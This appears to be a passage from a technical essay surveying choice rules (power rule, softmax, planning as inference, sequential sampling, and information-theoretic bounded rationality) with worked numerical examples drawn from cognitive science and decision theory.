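The power rule raises q(a) to the power k, which is correct only if every trial is a fresh draw. For the $36 and the gamble, each trial draws both the prize and the target it has to meet (or, equivalently, the coin toss) at random. A program could easily reuse one of these draws across trials by mistake. The table shows what happens with an even prior.

| Drawn anew for each trial | Weight of the $36 | Weight of the gamble | Chance of taking the $36 at k = 10 |
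|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and target | 0.6^k | 0.5^k | 86% |
| Target only | 0.6^k | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Prize only | 0.6 | 0.5^k | 99.8% |
| Neither | 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% |

The second row describes a program that plays the gamble once, then tests the same result k times. A $100 result passes every test, and a $0 result fails the first. The gamble's weight therefore stays at 0.5 for any k, while the weight of the $36 shrinks as k grows. At k = 2 the weights are 0.36 for the $36 and 0.5 for the gamble, so the program is already more likely to choose the gamble.

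A single success is good evidence that the gamble has paid $100. This does no harm when there is only one trial, because the program correctly counts how often the gamble succeeds. But if the program reuses the first trial's prize in later trials, a gamble that succeeded once is certain to succeed again, whereas the $36 still has only a 60% chance each time.

Testing one shared outcome k times gives an action a weight of p0(a) × E[u^k], the prior times the average of u^k over its possible outcomes, instead of p0(a) × q(a)^k. For k = 2, the average of u² equals q(a)² plus the variance of u, so an action gains weight by being unpredictable. For larger k, the program behaves like a single-success matcher whose utility function is u^k, under which only outcomes close to the best have much value. At k = 10, it would favour a 1% chance of $100 over a certain $36, since 0.6^10 is about 0.006, which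 is less than 0.01. As k grows without limit, it chooses whichever action has the best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is.

When the trials share one outcome, requiring more successes can also reduce average success, which never happens with independent trials. In the money example, someone choosing at random gets an average utility of 0.55, while someone who tests a shared prize ten times gets 0.501.

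Reusing the target causes the opposite mistake. A certain prize that meets the target once will meet it every time, but the gamble has to win k times in a row. The program in the third row of the table takes the $36 too often, though we might not notice because the $36 is the better option. If we replace the $36 with $16, which has a utility of 0.4, the gamble becomes the better option, but the program still takes the $16 prize 62% of the time at k = 2.

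If the program reuses both the prize and the target, it repeats the same comparison, and extra trials have no effect. Sally's program would do this if it checked one cookie ten times instead of running the machine ten times, and she would still press button b 90% of the time.

### Unknown facts about the world

It is easy to see that each trial needs a new prize. It is less obvious that the program also has to redraw facts that are already settled but that the agent does not know. Take the earlier choice between an established medicine that cures half of all patients and a new one that has a 30% chance of curing 90% and a 70% chance of curing 10%. The new medicine has a definite cure rate, so a programmer might draw that rate once for each proposal, then use it for all k imaginary patients. The new medicine's weight would then be

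0.3 × 0.9^k + 0.7 × 0.1^k,

compared with 0.5^k for the established one. The two medicines tie at k = 2. With an even prior, the doctor prescribes the new one 64% of the time at k = 3 and 99% at k = 10, although it gives the next patient only a 34% chance of a cure. If every trial draws the cure rate afresh, the new medicine's weight is 0.34^k, and the doctor prescribes it 24% of the time at k = 3 and 2% at k = 10.

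The shared calculation would be right if a doctor had to give the same medicine to ten patients and only ten cures counted as a success. The new medicine would then be far better, with a 10.5% chance of success compared with 0.1%. In that case k is the number of real patients. When k only sets the optimisation strength for a choice about one patient, the program has to redraw everything the doctor doesn't know, and should keep fixed what the doctor does know.

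A related mistake is to fix the unknown fact before the program proposes any actions. Tolpin and Dobkin find this mistake in an algorithm for pursuit games, and illustrate it with a version of their story in which Alice wants to avoid Bob. Bob goes to the first bar 55% of the time, so Alice should always go to the second. The algorithm instead samples a location for Bob and has Alice respond as if she knew it. She therefore goes to the second bar only 55% of the time, and the algorithm predicts that she will always avoid Bob. But she cannot see where he is, so she would avoid him on only 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of evenings, compared with 55% if she always went to the second bar.

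Requiring more successes does not help Alice while Bob's location stays fixed, because every trial gives the same result. If each trial draws a new location for him, she goes to the second bar 88% of the time when k = 10 successes are required, given an even prior.

Fixing the unknown fact first and then making k very large gives Thompson sampling, which prescribes the new medicine 30% of the time.

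### Wishful thinking in planning programs

Many planning programs weight actions by exponentiated utility instead of testing for success, and they can make the same mistake as the program that reuses a prize. A commenter on Gooen and Shovelain's LessWrong post *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* explains the problem. The commenter wants a program that chooses actions with probabilities proportional to p0(a) × exp(EU(a)), which is softmax over expected utility with β = 1. The obvious program proposes an action, draws one outcome and gives the pair a weight of exp(U). This weights each action by the average of exp(U) instead of exp of the average U. Because the exponential function rises ever more steeply, the best outcomes count for too much and the program chooses riskier actions too often, a bias the commenter calls "wishful thinking".

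In the money example with β = 1, the $36 gets a weight of exp(0.6) = 1.82 and the gamble gets (exp(1) + exp(0))/2 = 1.86, so the program chooses the gamble slightly more often. At β = 10 it chooses the $36 only 3.5% of the time, whereas softmax over expected utility would choose it 73% of the time. Raising β, which was meant to improve the agent's choices, mostly makes it take more risk.

Researchers who treat planning as inference have met the same problem. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, supposes that an "optimality" event with probability exp(reward) occurs at every step of a plan. This works when the outcome of each action is certain. Levine warns that when outcomes are random, one very good possibility can outweigh many likely and terrible ones. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational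 Inference*, call this "optimistic inference", meaning that the agent infers that chance events will turn out as its goal requires. They describe a correction by Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, based on the principle that an agent cannot control the randomness in its environment.

Averaging several outcomes before exponentiating reduces the problem. The program draws n outcomes of the proposed action and weights the action by exp(β × their average utility). The results for the money example at β = 10 are as follows.

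| Outcomes averaged, n | Chance of taking the $36 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 20 | 59% |
| 100 | 71% |
| Exact softmax | 73% |

The program needs 13 samples before it favours the better option. The average of a few outcomes still depends partly on luck, and exponentiating that average rewards good luck more than it penalises bad luck.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues use a formula that shows how much bias remains. They score a plan by

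(1/λ) × ln E[exp(λU)],

where a higher risk parameter λ makes the agent more attracted to risk, and the score approaches expected utility as λ approaches zero. Averaging n samples is equivalent to using this score with λ = β/n, so no finite number of samples removes the bias completely. For small λ, the extra log-weight that a risky action receives is about β² × variance / (2n). Doubling β therefore requires about four times as many samples to keep the bias the same.

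Another participant in the forum discussion uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any utility to a value between 0 and 1, and treats the result as a success probability. Unlike linear rescaling, this works for utilities with no upper or lower limit. But the commenter objects that it can treat actions with the same expected utility differently. For example, the standard sigmoid gives a guaranteed utility of 2 a success probability of 0.88, but gives an even gamble between 0 and 4 only 0.74, which makes the agent too cautious.

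### Drawing the number of successes at random

The commenter's solution is to draw the number of samples, n, from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. The program then draws n fresh outcomes of the proposed action and multiplies their utilities together to get the weight. Because the draws are independent, the average product of n utilities is EU(a)^n. Averaging over the possible values of n gives

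Σ (exp(−1) / n!) × EU(a)^n = exp(EU(a) − 1),

since the sum of x^n / n! over all n from zero upwards is exp(x). The constant exp(−1) cancels between actions, leaving exactly the softmax the commenter wanted. The utilities cannot be negative, but they can exceed 1, because the program uses them as weights and not as probabilities.

If we rescale the utilities to run from 0 to 1 and draw the number of required successes, n, from a Poisson distribution with mean β, the weight becomes exp(β × (q(a) − 1)), as in the random-trials program from the previous section. This weight is the average of the power rule's weights, q(a)^n, over the distribution of n. The power rule itself fixes the number of required successes at k.

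The two rules can still differ considerably when k and β are equal. For success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 with an even prior, a fixed k of 10 selects the better action with probability 0.983, while a Poisson mean β of 10 selects it with probability 0.881. The Poisson rule selects it less often because proposals with few trials are more likely to pass, and fewer trials separate the actions less. Among the proposals that pass, the average number of trials is β × q(a), which is 6 for the better action and 4 for the worse one. The Poisson rule would need a mean of about 20 to match the fixed rule's 0.983.

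The gap is much larger when success is rare. With success probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, a fixed k of 10 selects the better action 99.9% of the time, but a Poisson-distributed k with mean 10 selects it only 52.5% of the time. The two rules nearly agree when both probabilities are close to 1, because ln q is then close to q − 1.

The choice of zero also connects the two rules. If we extend the money scale downwards until it is 100 times as wide, the $36 has a utility of 0.996 and the gamble 0.995. A trial on this scale is equivalent to one that passes automatically 99% of the time and applies the original test 1% of the time. With k = 1,000, the number of times the program applies the original test is very nearly Poisson, with an average of about 10. The program takes the $36 73.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for softmax with β = 10. The power rule therefore approaches softmax over expected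 utility as the zero moves extremely far below any outcome the agent could face and k rises in proportion. This makes softmax the more natural rule when there is no obvious worst outcome, while the power rule suits an agent with a definite goal that it can fail to reach.

Dughmi and colleagues use the Poisson construction to allocate uncertain prizes according to people's stated preferences. They need exact softmax probabilities because relying on estimates can reward people for lying about their preferences. In their example, one urn always contains a person's second-favourite prize. The other contains either their favourite or their least favourite, with the least favourite slightly more likely. A system that picks the urn with the higher sample average will sometimes choose the second urn by mistake, so the person does better by pretending their favourite prize is worthless.

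Adding the same amount to every option's utility leaves softmax choice probabilities unchanged, which also makes a faster version of the program possible. In the original version, when even the best option has a utility well below 1, most proposals fail, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with β. The faster version estimates the highest expected utility, then raises every option's utility by the same amount so that the best option passes nearly every trial. The number of samples then grows roughly as the fourth power of β. The power rule does not allow this shortcut, because raising every success probability by the same amount would change the choice probabilities.

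## Repeated inference as accumulating evidence

An agent can run the k trials one at a time, supposing a success in each and updating its choice probabilities, until it has to act. Solway and Botvinick build their theory of planning on this procedure. They want to explain goal-directed choice, in which an animal predicts what its actions will lead to and how much it wants those outcomes. (In habitual choice, a situation triggers whatever action has been rewarded before.) They propose that the brain has a model of how actions produce rewards and uses it in reverse, assuming a reward and inferring which course of action best explains it.

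### One supposed reward at a time

A policy, π, is a rule for what to do in each situation. For a single choice it is just an action. Reward is again a yes-or-no event. In each round the agent supposes that the event occurred, applies Bayes' rule, and uses the result as its prior for the next round:

P_n(π) ∝ P(reward given π) × P_(n−1)(π),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". After n rounds, the agent has multiplied each policy's original prior by its reward probability n times:

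P_n(π) ∝ p0(π) × P(reward given π)^n.

For a single choice this is the power rule with k = n.

In the earlier example of a rat choosing between two levers, the foods worth 2 and 1 had reward probabilities of 1.00 and 0.75. Each round multiplies the odds of the better lever by 4/3, so with an even prior its probability is 0.571 after one round, 0.64 after two, 0.70 after three and 0.947 after ten.

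The agent learns nothing about the levers between rounds. Solway and Botvinick call the assumed reward a "fictive observation", and the agent makes the same one in every round. They give three reasons for repeating it: a habit may initially favour a worse action, the agent's sense of how good an outcome is may fluctuate, and a plan may have several steps that depend on each other.

### The parallel with perception

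Psychologists often study perceptual decisions with a cloud of moving dots. Some of the dots move in one direction while the rest move at random, and the viewer has to report that direction. Each glimpse gives weak evidence. In a drift-diffusion model, the viewer keeps a running total of the evidence, which drifts towards the correct answer on average but fluctuates at random. The viewer responds when the total reaches an upper or lower threshold.

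If each glimpse adds its log-likelihood ratio (the logarithm of how many times more probable the glimpse is under one answer than the other), accumulating evidence to a threshold becomes the sequential probability ratio test. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Raising the threshold makes the viewer slower but more accurate.

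For the levers, each round adds ln(1.00/0.75), or 0.288, to the log-odds. Without noise, the log-odds pass a threshold of 2.0 in round 7. If the foods were worth 2 and 1.8 instead, the probabilities would be 1.00 and 0.95, and the agent would need 39 rounds to pass the same threshold. With a threshold, the number of rounds therefore depends on how difficult the choice is.

The threshold also changes how the agent chooses. Under the power rule, the agent draws an action at random from its final probabilities, whereas Solway and Botvinick's agent takes whichever action reaches the threshold first. Without noise and with an even prior, this agent always chooses the better lever, even though that lever's probability may be only 88% when the agent stops.

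Mistakes come from noise in the agent's valuations, which can differ each time it considers an outcome. Suppose this noise adds a normally distributed amount with variance σ² to the log-odds in each round, and the agent stops when the log-odds reach θ or −θ. If we treat the rounds as a continuous process, the standard drift-diffusion formula gives the probability of choosing the better of two actions as

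1 / (1 + exp(−2θ × ln(q1/q2) / σ²)) = q1^k / (q1^k + q2^k), with k = 2θ/σ².

This is the power rule again, but k now depends on the threshold and the noise, and is no longer the number of rounds. The table uses σ² = 1 and an even prior.

| Threshold, θ | Equivalent k | Rewards of 2 and 1: better choice | Average rounds | Rewards of 2 and 1.8: better choice | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
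| 2 | 4 | 76% | 3.6 | 55% | 4.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 91% | 11.4 | 60% | 15.8 |
| 8 | 16 | 99% | 27.3 | 69% | 60.6 |

When the options are closer in value, the model chooses more slowly and less consistently, as in the experiments that Solway and Botvinick simulate. Monkeys choosing between two offers of juice nearly always took the better one when the difference was large, but their choices varied more as the offers became closer in value. In another study, capuchins took longer over closer choices. The simulated response times also have the long right tail typical of perceptual decisions. In 2012 Solway and Botvinick knew of no study that had measured the distribution of response times for choices between rewards, so the long tail was a prediction for those choices.

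Solway and Botvinick claim that their procedure, like the sequential probability ratio test, is guaranteed to give the lowest error rate for a given average decision time in a single choice. Their appendix supports this for two options by showing that the log-odds follow the same kind of path as in the test. However, the guarantee depends on the agent knowing how the evidence would be distributed under each answer. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar meals may not know whether one is much better or they are nearly the same. If they compare the meals for a long time and remain undecided, that suggests the meals are similar and further thought is not worthwhile.

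*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) argues that the best time to stop depends on what the agent is trying to learn. For choices between goods, the simple drift-diffusion model predicts response times that are too long when the options have similar value. If the thresholds and drift are constant, it also predicts that fast and slow decisions are equally accurate, but in many experiments people make their usual choice less often when they decide slowly.

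### Does repetition always find the best action?

The earlier proof for the power rule showed that, for a single choice without noise, repetition always finds the best action eventually. With noisy valuations, the agent can converge on an action with a lower average reward probability, contrary to Solway and Botvinick's claim that it converges on the one with the highest. Suppose one action always has a reward probability of 0.5, while the other's is 0.9 or 0.2 with equal chances in each round, for a higher average of 0.55. The agent multiplies the values from successive rounds, so two rounds, one at each value, give 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the fluctuating action and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the steady one. After ten rounds with five of each value, the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of the worse action, and they keep growing.

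With this kind of noise, the agent converges on the action with the highest average logarithm of reward probability. The problem does not affect the paper's simulations of simple choices, where every outcome has the same kind of noise and the better outcome scores higher on both measures.

### Planning more than one move

The two-step T-maze shows how one round of inference can favour the wrong first turn. A rat that turns left at the first junction chooses between cheese (worth 4) and nothing (0) at the second. If it turns right, it chooses between carrots (3) and water (2). The best plan is to turn left and go for the cheese. But if the rat is equally likely to go either way at the second junction, turning left is worth 2 on average and turning right is worth 2.5.

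If we code only the final reward, the four probabilities are 1.00 for cheese, 0.50 for nothing, 0.875 for carrots and 0.75 for water. After one round with an even prior, the two plans that begin with a left turn have a combined weight of 1.5, and the two that begin with a right turn have 1.625. The rat therefore turns left with probability 48%, although the route to the cheese is already the most probable single plan.

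Repeating the inference over whole plans corrects this. After n rounds, the weights are 1 + 0.5^n for left and 0.875^n + 0.75^n for right. The weight of the route to the cheese stays at 1 while the others shrink, so left becomes more likely than right from the third round.

The plan has to stay the same in every round, just as Sally's program has to use the same button for every run. Suppose the rat instead fixes only its first turn and redraws the second at random, with even chances, each round. Turning left then has an average reward probability of 0.75 in every round, compared with 0.8125 for turning right, so repetition makes the rat increasingly sure of the wrong turn. This calculation would be right if the rat were going to turn at random at the second junction. But a rat that can choose its second turn should treat that turn as part of the action and redraw only what it cannot control.

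Solway and Botvinick's algorithm updates the probabilities at each junction separately, using the current probabilities at the other junctions. The table compares the three methods.

| Rounds | Left turn, whole plans | Left turn, junctions updated separately | Left turn, second move redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 48% | 47% | 46% |
| 5 | 58% | 51% | 40% |
| 10 | 76% | 67% | 31% |

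Updating the junctions separately works here because the rat becomes more likely to choose the cheese at the second junction, which makes turning left more attractive. The paper offers a proof that this always leads to the best plan. It shows that the best option at each junction, given the current plans for the others, gains probability in every round, and argues that the last decisions settle first and the earlier ones follow.

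But a probability can keep rising without ever approaching 1. Suppose turning right has a reward probability of 0.9, while turning left leads to ten moves, one with a reward probability of 1 and nine with 0. The ten moves initially average 0.1, so the probability of turning left falls from 50% to 10% after one round and about 2% after two. The rat then gives so little weight to going left that it almost stops learning which of the ten moves is best. The good move's probability never rises above about 21%, and the rat settles on turning right. With the same starting probabilities, inference over whole plans would favour the best plan from round 22 onwards.

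There is also no guarantee about speed for plans with several steps, because, as Solway and Botvinick point out, the optimality of the sequential probability ratio test does not carry over to them.

### What the simulations reproduce

A standard test of goal-directed behaviour is to make one outcome less attractive, for example by letting an animal eat its fill of one food. Rats then press the lever less often for that food. The model reproduces this when the food's value drops from 2 to 0, without any new experience of pressing the lever. It also reproduces a study in which rats learned to press two levers in a particular order for each of two foods, then favoured the sequence for the food they had not been fed.

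Another simulation puts a barrier in the left arm of the T-maze, and climbing it reduces utility by 2. The cheese is then worth 2 overall, less than the carrots, and the model turns right. Rats also avoid barriers unless the extra food is worth the effort.

In a further experiment, pressing a lever produced a preferred food 5% of the time, and pulling a chain produced a less preferred food equally often. Rats favoured the lever at first, but shifted towards the chain once the experimenters began delivering the preferred food at the same rate whatever the rats did. The model makes the same switch, but its coding of reward makes it very slow to favour the lever initially. The lever's reward probability is about 0.517 and the chain's is 0.508, because getting no food counts as 0.5. Without noise, the model needs more than 180 rounds to reach 95% confidence in the lever, compared with five if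 getting no food counted as zero.

The same simulation produces optimistic beliefs. The lever delivers the preferred food 5% of the time, but after conditioning on a reward, the model assigns this outcome a probability of 8%. The choices remain sound because the model compares actions using the correct outcome probabilities. Solway and Botvinick suggest that this might help explain why people are more confident of winning a draw when they choose their own ticket. The usual explanation is that choosing makes people feel in control.

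They also build a neural-network version of the theory. In it, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, accumulates evidence supplied by the orbitofrontal cortex, where many neurons respond to the value of an outcome. The model can plan several moves in parallel, as neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex appeared to do in a maze task. The paper acknowledges that recordings from rats fit the model less well, because cells in the hippocampus appeared to represent possible future positions one after another.

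### Later tests of the theory

The T-maze simulation predicts that when one side has the best outcome and the other has the higher average, the agent will lean towards the higher average before switching to the side with the best outcome. *Continuous track paths reveal additive evidence integration in multistep decision making* (Buc Calderon, Dewulf and colleagues, 2017) tested this by tracking the hand movements of 20 people. In a typical trial, people chose between a pair of rewards worth 3 and 9 and a pair worth 7 and 8, then chose one reward from the pair they had chosen. Even when they chose the pair with the 9, their hands first moved slightly towards the 7 and 8.

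The result counts against models in which only the best reward on each side influences the first movement. But it does not show that people infer actions from supposed rewards, because Buc Calderon and colleagues found that a rival model predicts the same detour. That model adds up the evidence for the rewards on each side, while the rewards within each pair suppress each other.

Solway and Botvinick (2015) compared 13 models of two-step decisions and favoured one that accumulates evidence for every complete path in parallel. Evidence grows in proportion to reward, so the model responds to differences between rewards rather than ratios, like softmax over expected utility. Li (2026), in *Joint Modeling of Choices and Response Times in Multi-stage Decisions*, repeated the comparison with 45 new participants. The whole-path model again did best when Li fitted average accuracy and response times,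 but a model that uses only the immediate rewards at each step did better when Li fitted the full distribution of response times.

The whole-path model had matched the averages partly by making unrealistically fast second choices. With the parameters fitted to those averages, it made the second choice almost immediately in 58% of trials, because the evidence from the first stage had already passed the second threshold. Neither model fully reproduced the response times, so Li does not conclude that people ignore future rewards. In a separate mathematical analysis of two-step choices, Li finds that the best thresholds fall as deliberation continues, whereas Solway and Botvinick's simulations kept them constant.

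People under time pressure may also simplify their plans. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* describes an experiment in which increasing time pressure made people plan fewer steps ahead and rely on habitual values for the later steps. An agent that plans this way could run many rounds of inference and still choose badly, because repetition only sharpens its preference among the short plans it considers.

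## Limited samples and the cost of a sharper choice

Time pressure limits how far ahead people plan, and may also limit how many possibilities they consider before each choice. If k or β measured such a limit, an agent's imperfect choices would show how much thinking it could do. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) studies an agent that has accurate beliefs but can use them only by imagining possible states of the world. It imagines each state with the probability it assigns to that state, then takes the action that does best on average across the states it imagined.

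Suppose a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel believes the bridge is faster with probability 0.6. If she imagines the traffic once before each trip and picks the route that was faster, she takes the bridge on 60% of trips, which is probability matching. She would take it almost every time if she instead imagined the traffic hundreds of times before each trip and picked the route that was faster most often.

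One sample gives exact matching only when one option is right and the others are wrong. If two medicines cure 90% and 60% of patients, both might cure the same imagined patient. Suppose a doctor imagines one patient's response to each medicine and tosses a coin if the results are the same. If the two responses are independent, the doctor prescribes the better medicine 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a matcher.

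### How many samples are worth taking?

Vul and colleagues assume that the only drawback of drawing a sample is the time it takes, and that the agent faces a long series of decisions. The important quantity is the time it takes to act divided by the time it takes to draw a sample. If acting takes ten times as long as drawing a sample, drawing ten samples doubles the time spent on each decision.

The agent does not know in advance how hard a decision will be, so they assume that the probability of the better option is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. An agent that follows the majority of n samples, with n odd, is then right with an average probability of

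3/4 − 1 / (4 × (n + 2)).

Guessing is correct 50% of the time and maximising 75%. The first sample raises accuracy from 50% to about 67%, which is two-thirds of the possible improvement. The table shows how many correct choices the agent makes in the time it would take to make 100 guesses.

| Samples per decision | Average accuracy | Correct choices, ratio of 10 | Correct choices, ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
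| 0 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 61 | 66 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 54 | 68 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 48 | 68 |
| 15 | 73.5% | 29 | 64 |

At a ratio of 10, the agent does best with one sample. At 100, three and five samples are almost equally good. If a mistake loses as much as a correct choice gains, Vul and colleagues recommend one sample for ratios below 10. If mistakes carry no penalty and acting is quick enough, the agent should guess without sampling. Vul and colleagues put the threshold for taking any samples at a ratio of 2, although the averages above give 3.

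They consider a ratio of about 10 reasonable for laboratory tasks, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a possibility might take a few hundred milliseconds, but they admit this is speculation. The best number of samples grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of options, and reaches 75 in the most favourable case they tested.

The argument depends on the agent having something else to do with the time it saves. Someone making a single important decision, with no deadline, does not have this reason to stop after one sample. An agent that takes only a few samples can also miss a rare disaster. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. A player who imagines one spin overlooks the bullet five times out of six, and one who imagines five spins still overlooks it 40% of the time. They suggest that an agent could reduce this risk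 by imagining high-stakes outcomes more often than their probabilities warrant.

The number of samples is also a poor measure of total computation. Vul and colleagues count only exact, independent samples, and a common sampling algorithm may need many steps to produce one.

### Majority and unanimity

A majority vote among n samples is much less decisive than the power rule with k = n. To get the power rule from samples, the driver can draw n of them, choose the bridge if they all favour the bridge or the tunnel if they all favour the tunnel, and otherwise discard all n and draw again. The two methods give these results when the driver's belief in the bridge is 0.6.

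| Samples in a set | Takes the bridge, majority | Takes the bridge, unanimous sets only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 77.1% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 88.4% |
| 35 | 88.6% | over 99.999% |

Unanimity looks better in the table because the discarded samples are left out. Only 8.8% of sets of five are unanimous, so the driver needs on average about 11 sets, or 57 samples, for each decision. Abandoning a set at the first disagreement reduces the average to 34 samples, but a majority vote among 35 samples is about as reliable as a unanimous set of five.

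The driver can save more samples by stopping as soon as one route is five samples ahead, which is a form of the threshold stopping described earlier. Vul and colleagues give the probability of choosing the better option when the required lead is T as

p^T / (p^T + (1 − p)^T).

This is the power rule with k = T. A lead of five gives the same 88.4%, after 19 samples on average. An agent whose choices fit k = 5 might therefore have used 57, 34 or 19 samples, depending on its method. If the driver were 90% sure of the bridge, reaching a lead of five would take about six samples.

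The k equivalent to a majority vote of fixed size depends on the belief. With five samples, k is 1.9 for a belief of 0.6 and 2.2 for a belief of 0.9. For close decisions, the equivalent k grows roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so doubling k takes about four times as many samples.

Vul and colleagues estimated k from people's choices in 25 experiments on probability matching, then converted it into a number of samples using the formula for a required lead. The estimated number rose with the amount of money at stake (correlation 0.61). If the participants had used majority votes, the same choices would imply a different number of samples.

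### A charge for moving away from the prior

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, model limited agents without assuming that they count samples. The agent starts from its action prior and pays for moving away from it. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

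D(P, p0) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / p0(a)).

The divergence is zero if the agent keeps its prior. If it starts with two equally likely actions and ends up certain to choose one of them, the divergence is ln 2, or one bit. The agent picks the choice probabilities P that maximise

F(P) = Σ P(a) × U(a) − (1/β) × D(P, p0),

where U(a) is the utility of action a, or its expected utility if the outcome is uncertain.

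The solution is softmax. To prove this, let P* be the softmax distribution, p0(a) × exp(β × U(a)) / Z, where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives β × U(a) = ln(P*(a)/p0(a)) + ln Z. If we substitute this into F(P), the terms containing p0 cancel, leaving

F(P) = (1/β) × (ln Z − D(P, P*)).

A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. F is therefore largest when P = P*. Each unit of divergence from the prior carries a penalty of 1/β, so the penalty for departing from the prior is small when β is high.

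Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, also derives softmax from a ceiling on the divergence. The agent maximises expected utility within the ceiling, and β takes the value at which the divergence reaches it. The two versions give different predictions when the stakes change. With expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.4, an even prior and β = 10, the agent chooses the better action 88% of the time. If both utilities halve, an agent with a fixed penalty per unit of divergence chooses it only 73% of the time. An agent with a fixed ceiling still chooses it 88% of the time, because its β rises to 20. So β is a stable property of the agent only if the penalty is fixed.

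The power rule is the case where U(a) = ln q(a) and β = k. It maximises

Σ P(a) × ln q(a) − (1/k) × D(P, p0),

so the charge is 1/k per unit of divergence. However, this agent values the logarithm of its success probability. It considers an improvement from 1% to 2% as valuable as one from 40% to 80%. If it simply wanted to succeed as often as possible, we would use q(a) as the utility, and the same charge would give softmax over expected utility.

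The formula also does not show that the agent lacks any resource. Multiplying it by k gives the expected log-probability of k successes minus the divergence from the prior, and every use of Bayes' rule maximises an expression of this form. The reasoner in the earlier coin example, who updated the odds after seeing one toss land heads, maximised such an expression without being short of time or computing power. Ortega and colleagues make the related point in a footnote that, for any policy, we can construct an objective for which it is optimal.

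### Two measures of cost

Ortega and colleagues also prove that rejection sampling produces the softmax probabilities exactly. The agent draws an action from its prior and accepts it with probability

exp(β × (U(a) − U*)),

where U* is a target at least as high as the utility of the best action. The probability of drawing and accepting an action is p0(a) × exp(β × U(a)) multiplied by exp(−β × U*). The last factor is the same for every action, so it cancels when we compare them. On average, the agent needs exp(β × U*) / Z proposals.

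If the utility is ln q(a), β is k, and the target is 0 (the utility of certain success), the acceptance probability is q(a)^k and the procedure is Sally's program. The table shows how much sampling this takes when the success probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and the prior is even.

| Required successes, k | Chooses the better action | Divergence from the prior | Average proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
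| 1 | 60.0% | 0.03 bits | 2 |
| 5 | 88.4% | 0.48 bits | 23 |
| 10 | 98.3% | 0.88 bits | 325 |
| 20 | 99.97% | 0.996 bits | about 54,700 |

The divergence can never exceed one bit, because an agent that starts with two equally likely actions can at most become certain to choose one of them, but the number of proposals grows without limit as k increases. Each proposal also requires simulated trials. Even if the program abandons an action at its first failure, it runs about 45 trials across all proposals at k = 5 and about 675 at k = 10.

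An exact formula connects the two measures:

log2(average proposals) = D in bits + k × Σ P(a) × log2(1/q(a)).

At k = 10, the left side is 8.3 bits. The divergence contributes 0.9 bits and the last term contributes 7.5, because even the better action rarely succeeds ten times in a row. Halving both success probabilities leaves the agent's choices and the divergence unchanged, but raises the average number of proposals at k = 5 from 23 to 727.

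The agent could avoid most of these rejections by setting the target to the utility of the best action, ln 0.6. It would then accept each action with probability (q(a)/0.6)^k and need fewer than two proposals on average, however large k was. Sally's program needs only the outcomes of simulated trials, but this method requires the agent to know the success probabilities, and an agent that knows both could choose the action with the higher one directly.

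Rejection sampling is more useful when there are too many options to check them all. Ortega and colleagues simulate a choice among a million policies whose utilities are the squares of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. With the target set to 1, an agent with β = 10 inspects about 19 policies and gets a utility of 0.89 on average. With β = 100, it inspects about 199 and gets 0.99. The number it inspects depends on how the utilities are distributed, so adding another million policies with the same distribution would not change it.

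Even so, when policies are easy to compare, an agent would do slightly better than softmax by inspecting 19 random policies and keeping the best, which would average 0.905. Ortega and colleagues point out that rejection sampling can accept a policy without comparing it with any others, which makes it easy to run in parallel.

### Does the charge describe a real limit?

An agent that can calculate q(a) exactly has no computational reason to follow the power rule. Raising the success probabilities to the tenth power is hardly more work than raising them to the fifth, and picking the largest is easier than either. If k reflects a limit, the limit must come from having to sample, from missing information or from the cost function we assume.

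Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, treat a decision as a series of small steps, each of which makes two options' probabilities more unequal. Any function that rises with every step can serve as a cost, and the actual cost depends on the method. Finding an item among 1,000 can take 1,000 checks if the list is unsorted, but about 10 if it is sorted and each check rules out half the remaining items. They suggest that the Kullback–Leibler divergence may represent the minimum cost for any method. On that reading, the one-bit limit in the table is compatible with 54,700 proposals, because Sally's program is a very inefficient way to decide.

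Other cost functions lead to other choice rules. Suppose the agent maximises expected utility minus a weight times the sum of the squared changes in its choice probabilities. With expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and an even prior, it chooses the better action 75% of the time at a weight of 0.2 and always chooses it at a weight of 0.1. Softmax never reaches certainty at any weight above zero. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) uses the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move between actions. The paper deliberately leaves open what causes the processing limit. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) assumes that a fast, intuitive system favours options that are easy to select and that a slower system sometimes overrides it. How often the slower system intervenes then controls the quality of the choices.

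Ortega and colleagues argue that letting an agent decide how much thinking is worthwhile leads to an infinite regress, because that decision itself takes thought. In Ortega and Lee (2014), *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, the agent therefore tries to maximise expected utility but runs out of resources. To an observer, it looks as if the agent had been maximising utility minus a penalty.

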